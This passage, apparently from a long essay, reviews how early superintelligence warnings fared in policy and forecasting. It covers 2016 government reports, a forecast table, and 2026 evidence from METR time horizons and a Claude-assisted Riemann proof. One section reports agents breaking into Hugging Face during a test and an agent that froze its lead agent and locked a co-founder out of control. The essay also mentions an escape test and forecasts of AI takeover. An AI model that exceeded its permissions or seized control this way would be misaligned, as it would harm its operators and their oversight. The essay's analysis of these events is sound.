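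"Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence", a 2016 White House report, agreed with what it called a consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy" because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best preparation for speculative dangers was to work on existing problems of security, privacy and safety, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities.

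This resembles the argument by which "Concrete Problems" had won over sceptics. It works well for research grants but less well for other policies. A government that took the danger seriously might start talks with rival countries early, because treaties take years, or require companies to report their most ambitious projects. It would have no reason to do either just to protect people's privacy. The conclusion that policy should be the same in both cases therefore holds only for mild policies.

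Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist who had published a book on the subject in 2002, thought the officials had been too relaxed. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, an essay from SSEC, a research centre at the University of Wisconsin, he argued that human brains are roughly equal in intelligence but artificial ones would vary as much as ships and buildings do. People who could afford a bigger brain would become richer, and could then buy an even bigger one. Ordinary people would eventually be unable to follow the most important political discussions. Like Pueyo, he worried about who would own the machines, a question the officials' passage on superintelligence does not discuss.

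The warnings reached President Barack Obama, who told *Wired* that autumn, in an interview MIRI quotes, that he had spoken to "folks like Elon Musk" who were concerned about superintelligence. He saw some prudence in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was coming, in time for a later generation to work out what to do. But he thought it was still a fairly long way off, and had told his national security staff to worry more about nearer dangers.

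The officials had asked researchers what such benchmarks might be. One answer was a robot that could do the full range of household cleaning as well as a person. Another was a single method that worked in areas where AI had needed several. The technical challenge researchers mentioned most often was transfer learning, which means applying what a program has learned in one task to a new one. The report also recommended asking experts for forecasts repeatedly, to see whether their opinions changed. Unlike most of the report, these modest proposals are about superintelligence, and Obama's remark makes it plausible that Musk influenced them.

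The government also heard from people who wanted it to ignore the subject. The US Chamber of Commerce said fears of rogue AI were hypothetical and rested on a misunderstanding of what AI is. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged in "science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". But a respondent from the aircraft maker Boeing thought that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". MIRI chose which replies to reprint, so readers can't tell from them which opinion was more common.

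In December 2016 the White House published a second report, about automation and jobs. It cited estimates of the share of jobs threatened by automation that ranged from 9%, by Arntz and colleagues, to 47%, by Frey and Osborne. On jobs, officials accepted that the government had to act, and they recommended education, training and more help for workers who lost their jobs.

British politicians also concentrated on nearer problems. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published its report on robotics and AI in October 2016, the same month as the White House report. The committee thought it too soon for general regulation, but wanted the government to improve digital skills and set up a standing commission on the social, ethical and legal effects of AI. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee published a much longer report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, which dealt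 mainly with subjects such as access to data, work, prejudice and health care. It proposed five principles for AI, the last of which was that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". This principle would rule out Wiener's war-game machine, but it applies to quite simple weapons as much as to a superintelligence.

The European Parliament came closest to adopting the warning, but weakened it before passing its resolution on robotics. The first draft, in May 2016, stated that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades and that, if people did not prepare, this could threaten their control over their own creation and perhaps the survival of the species. The version that Parliament passed on 16 February 2017 omitted these threats and stated only that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term. The rest of the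 resolution was mostly about who should pay when a robot causes damage. Parliament also proposed a European agency and requested monitoring of the effects on jobs.

Galanos traces the influence of the warnings into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. The American report gives this limited support, because it mentions the industry leaders' statements. The European Parliament's first draft repeats the content of the warnings but does not show where the drafters got it. However, a government paper can mention a warning without changing its recommendations in response. Officials in both Washington and Strasbourg considered the danger and chose policies about other things, which was not unreasonable in 2016, given what most AI researchers were telling them. The warnings therefore had much less effect on policy than on research or on the founding of OpenAI.

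### Links to later law and company policy

In 2018 the California legislature passed a resolution endorsing the Asilomar principles. Another resolution, introduced there in 2023 and available on LegiScan, lists all 23 principles, including the one on superintelligence. Such resolutions only express an opinion and do not bind companies.

The link to European law is less direct but more important. The EU's first draft of its AI Act, in 2021, had no separate rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, which Musk's gift had helped to establish, was already lobbying for the Act to cover them when ChatGPT appeared. The law that passed in 2024 sets extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models, though ChatGPT's fame probably persuaded more politicians than the institute did.

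Some of the companies' later policies came from people the early grants brought together. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, helped Open Philanthropy review the grant applications in 2015 and was a lead author on "Concrete Problems" a year later. Paul Christiano received a grant to work on how machines could learn human values. In 2017 he, Amodei and others published the method of training on human feedback that companies later adapted for chatbots. Christiano was already working on these questions and might have reached the same result without the grant, so the method can't simply be credited to Musk's funding.

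In response to the fear of a race, OpenAI promised in its April 2018 charter to stop competing and help if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building general AI first. This was a striking commitment because the founders had discussed Google for years as the competitor they had to beat. But OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and it could easily decide that none was.

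Musk eventually sued OpenAI, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, of abandoning its charitable mission for profit. OpenAI (2025) replied in a court filing that its mission had always been to ensure that AI able to outperform people benefits all humanity. Goldman (2026) reported on 18 May 2026, in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, that the jury had deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge agreed. The jurors therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission (Michigan Public, 2026).

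## Whether superintelligence was too distant to warn about

White House officials set superintelligence aside in 2016 partly because they thought general AI was decades away, and Andrew Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Enough time has passed to check some of what both sides expected, but the most important forecasts are still unresolved. The table lists claims from 2014 to 2019 that gave a date or described something people could later check.

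| Date | Who | Claim | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom | A program might beat the world champion at Go in about a decade | Too late: AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and the top-ranked player in 2017 |
| 2014 | Hawking and co-authors | People may lose control of AI in the long term, after advances in "the coming decades" | Open |
| November 2014 | Elon Musk | "Something seriously dangerous" may happen within five years, or ten at most | Too early |
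| January 2015 | Bart Selman | Computers are unlikely to become great programmers or mathematicians | Wrong about mathematics, and looks wrong about programming |
| 2015 | Andrew Ng | AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years | Open, but looks much too late |
| 2016 | Machine-learning researchers (Grace's survey) | Programs will match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, around 2050 | Too late: they did so by the end of 2025 |
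| 2016 | 80 AAAI fellows (Etzioni's poll) | 92.5% say superintelligence is more than 25 years away or will never come | Open until 2041 |
| October 2016 | White House report | General AI is at least decades away | Open until at least 2036 |
| June 2017 | Elon Musk | Machines will beat people at everything by about 2030 to 2040 | Open |
| January 2018 | Rodney Brooks | The next big thing in AI will come between 2023 and 2027 | Right, by his own scoring |
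| 2019 | Stuart Russell | Superintelligence may take about eighty years, a deliberately cautious guess | Open |

Musk made his 2014 forecast in a comment on the website Edge, and the comment soon disappeared. He wrote that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast AI was improving. In 2019, the AI program causing the most alarm could write passable paragraphs. By 2024, chatbots were widely used, but few people would have said that anything as serious as Musk had in mind had happened. In 2020 he told *The New York Times* that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years, which was also too early.

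Some of the errors in the other direction were larger. The researchers in Grace's survey were off by about 25 years on the Putnam math competition, and they did not expect programs to routinely prove publishable theorems until about 2060. Selman was also wrong about mathematics, although he had noticed early that AI was speeding up.

Counting failed forecasts would be an unfair way to decide between the two sides, because a five-year forecast can fail within five years, while a forecast of several centuries can fail early only if superintelligence arrives. Most people who issued warnings also avoided predicting that it would arrive soon. Russell's estimate of eighty years was longer than the typical researcher's at the time. He and Musk agreed about the danger but disagreed by decades about when it would come.

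### Signs that people watched for

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI argued that no event would make everyone agree that human-level AI was close. He described a conference panel where most of the famous researchers thought it was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one of them said programs would not reach 80% on Winograd schemas, puzzles like Etzioni's sentence about the Styrofoam ball and the table. This forecast seems to have only just held, since programs passed 80% in 2019 and reached about 90% by the end of that year.

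When a program passed a test for human-level AI, few people concluded that such AI was near. It seemed more likely that the test had been too easy. In 2016, researchers suggested to the White House some signs of progress toward human-level AI. One was a single method that works in many areas, which has largely arrived, since one language model can translate, write programs and answer legal questions. Another was a household cleaning robot, which nobody has built.

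In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, tried to design a test that programs could not pass by memorising. His puzzles use small coloured grids, and the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few worked examples. The best program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of them. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 solved 88%, after training on published puzzles of the same type and using an enormous amount of computing. It did badly on a harder set that Chollet released soon afterwards, though later systems have done better on that set.

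*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a test score can usually show which of two systems is better, but not by how much. One more point might require a tiny improvement or a huge one, so a rise from 20% to 88% does not mean that programs became four times as intelligent.

### From an hour to a week

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to interpret. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly programming, and give the same tasks to an AI. They then estimate how long a task can take people before the AI fails more than half the time, and call this length the AI's time horizon.

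In early 2025, the best public models could finish tasks that take a person about an hour. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are consistent, since going from 1 hour to 40 takes a little over five doublings, or about 19 months at that rate.

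Long tasks are hard to measure. METR had to find longer tasks because most in its original set took people eight hours or less, as its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. The full title of METR's post about the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

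A more serious weakness is that a computer can check the answers to most of these tasks. Companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which is much easier when software can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on other kinds of work might not have sped up as much.

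METR therefore added some tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

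OpenAI's figures for its own research are also much lower than METR's time horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring a training run, but only 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that run finished models.

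In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam considers figures like these the best evidence against an imminent superintelligence. He argues that real work is far messier than a test, and that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing. He is right that an AI that finishes a week-long test task half the time may struggle with an afternoon's work in a real laboratory.

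But the disagreement is smaller than it looks. In October OpenAI's agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March, so the length they could manage at a given success rate had at least roughly doubled in seven months. If they now manage three-hour tasks about half the time and that length doubles every seven months, they would reach a 2,000-hour task, about a year of one person's work, in spring 2032. With METR's figures of 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, they would reach it in the middle of 2028.

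Either trend could slow, and an AI that completes half of such tasks would not necessarily be a superintelligence. But even the date based on a measure that Naam prefers is only four years later than the other.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Good's intelligence explosion requires AI to improve AI, and El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed the process. He pointed out that every important new design had come from people and that attempts at self-improvement had levelled off after one or two rounds. He also thought progress was becoming more expensive, because spending on research was rising while scores on a common test rose more slowly each year. But that test has a maximum score, so gains had to shrink as models approached it.

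METR then worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the increase to AI use. If METR is right, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

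This is the best evidence so far that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but the speedup is not yet an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants. An explosion would require each improvement to speed up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next one, and METR's figure cannot show whether that will continue. METR saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months but said it had little confidence in this conclusion.

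Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, to keep it from competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Outsiders could check Anthropic's most famous claim of 2026 much more thoroughly. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Under the hypothesis, the zeta function, which is connected with the primes, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2.

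In August, an unreleased version of Claude produced a new result about the zeta function while failing to prove the hypothesis. Anthropic says that Claude offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis itself was no closer to being solved. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof.

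He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) announced a day later that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis rather than an easier one. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof, so a bug in one of them is unlikely to explain the result.

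When Wang warned about superintelligence on 22 November, Giella still reported that nobody had checked Alpöge's work, but this was already out of date. The Lean community has verified the proof of the original hypothesis, though mathematicians do not yet understand it. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute calls the announcement historic and expects that understanding the proof will be arduous. The institute offers $1 million for a solution and had not decided by December whether to pay Alpöge, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the code to 76,000 lines.

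Claude did not find the proof alone. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. He found a substitute for a technique that does not work on whole numbers, and Claude then supplied the crucial steps. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end, and admitted that his summary of Claude's part "might make zero sense".

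The proof refutes Selman's doubt about great mathematics about as clearly as one result could. It is weaker evidence about intelligence in general, because software can check answers more reliably in mathematics than in any other subject. A single success also does not show how many attempts failed or what they cost. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, an Israeli report based on the BBC's, cites estimates that AI companies spend tens of millions of dollars on computing for such problems. It adds that mathematicians have less confidence in OpenAI's September claim to have solved another of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids.

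Gates expected machines to take over many jobs first and become superintelligent a few decades later. That order now looks doubtful, because an AI has done mathematics that no person could do, while most offices still employ roughly the same people as before.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and in other incidents that year companies' agents also exceeded their permissions. Some were small. In *AI #196*, thezvi quotes Sy Campos, whose start-up uses a group of agents. One of them took over the group, froze the lead agent and locked a co-founder out of his main way of controlling them. According to Campos, the trouble began when a question about an old security flaw set off a content filter and stopped the lead agent.

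These incidents bear on the claim that almost any goal gives a capable machine a reason to gain resources and avoid interference. Bostrom argued this from theory in 2012, before there were any such agents to observe, so incidents that fit his argument are some evidence for it. They don't refute Pinker, since an agent with no wish to dominate may still break into a computer if that helps with its task.

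The incidents also count against LeCun's faith in competent builders. OpenAI employs some of the best engineers in the field, and its safeguards failed.

In the incidents that companies have disclosed, people found out what the agents were doing and were able to act. These incidents are not evidence that superintelligence is near, or that people could not stop one. So far they fit Rohin Shah's expectation that smaller failures would come first. Anthropic has since published Siren, a test of whether agents will try to escape from 26 sealed computer environments when something tempts them to. But people can learn only from the failures they notice, and more capable agents may be better at hiding them.

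### What sceptics can still say

Yann LeCun argues that language models will not lead to human-level AI because they learn mainly from text and have a poor understanding of the physical world. He has left Meta to start a company that takes a different approach. Brooks's robots are good evidence for his argument, since no robot can reliably clean a house even though a program can help to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But the argument applies only to language models, so even if LeCun is right, superintelligence could still arrive fairly soon if his own method works.

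Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks are unreliable in situations unlike their training, and that researchers should combine them with programs that follow explicit rules. The Riemann proof gives his argument some support. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Claude is statistical while Lean is strictly logical, and that mathematicians trust the proof because Lean checked it. But the proof also shows that engineers can already combine the two, so the unreliability of neural networks may not delay progress for long.

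In ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang argues that AI research is much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so machines are already past the hard part and mainly lack knowledge of the field, context and know-how. METR's results on judgement suggest that these may be harder to supply than he implies. Choosing which experiment is worth a month of computing is a different skill from proving a theorem that somebody else has chosen, and it takes much longer to find out whether the choice was good.

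Forecasters disagree about how quickly machines will acquire this skill. Thezvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. The same post puts the chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. The METR report on Anthropic shortened many of these forecasts. Thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it was odd that people had needed METR to confirm what the companies were already saying.

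At the other end, AI Impacts' respondents gave even odds of machines doing every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098, though they answered in December 2024, before most of the progress described here. These forecasts are partly about different events, since AI could take over AI research in 2028 while plumbing still required people for another thirty years.

### Timing, danger and the decision to speak

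Musk was wrong in 2014 about when serious danger would arrive. Hawking and his co-authors may well turn out to be right, but "the coming decades" was a vague forecast, and they deserve less credit for it than they would for a date. Russell's estimate of eighty years now looks too long, and Ng's estimate of hundreds of years looks like the worst of the four.

The people who gave these warnings could be right about timing and wrong about danger. If superintelligence arrived in 2030 and did what people wanted, Musk's later forecast would have been correct and his fear mistaken. He could also have been much too early and still right about the danger, for example if superintelligence arrived in 2090 and killed everyone. The evidence about danger is still indirect because nobody can observe how a superintelligence behaves until one exists.

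Whether the warnings were justified depends on what people could know at the time. In the survey that Bostrom used, the median respondent gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. Someone in 2014 might have accepted these figures and thought it would take 20 years to learn how to make such a machine safe. Even if the work began at once, it would not finish until 2034. If the probability rises evenly between the survey's two dates, the chance that the machine would arrive before then was more than one in three. The most cited researchers gave later dates, which reduce the chance to about one in four. Either figure was a good reason to start, and would have been even if AI had made no progress since.

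Musk's short timeline is harder to defend. He based it on what he had seen at companies like DeepMind. His readers could not check that evidence, and the forecast would have been poorly supported even if it had come true.

Later events also partly support Littman's objection that it was too early to design safeguards, since the first grants paid for rather little work on deep learning. Researchers who started in 2015 gained several years, but they spent some of that time studying machines that nobody went on to build.
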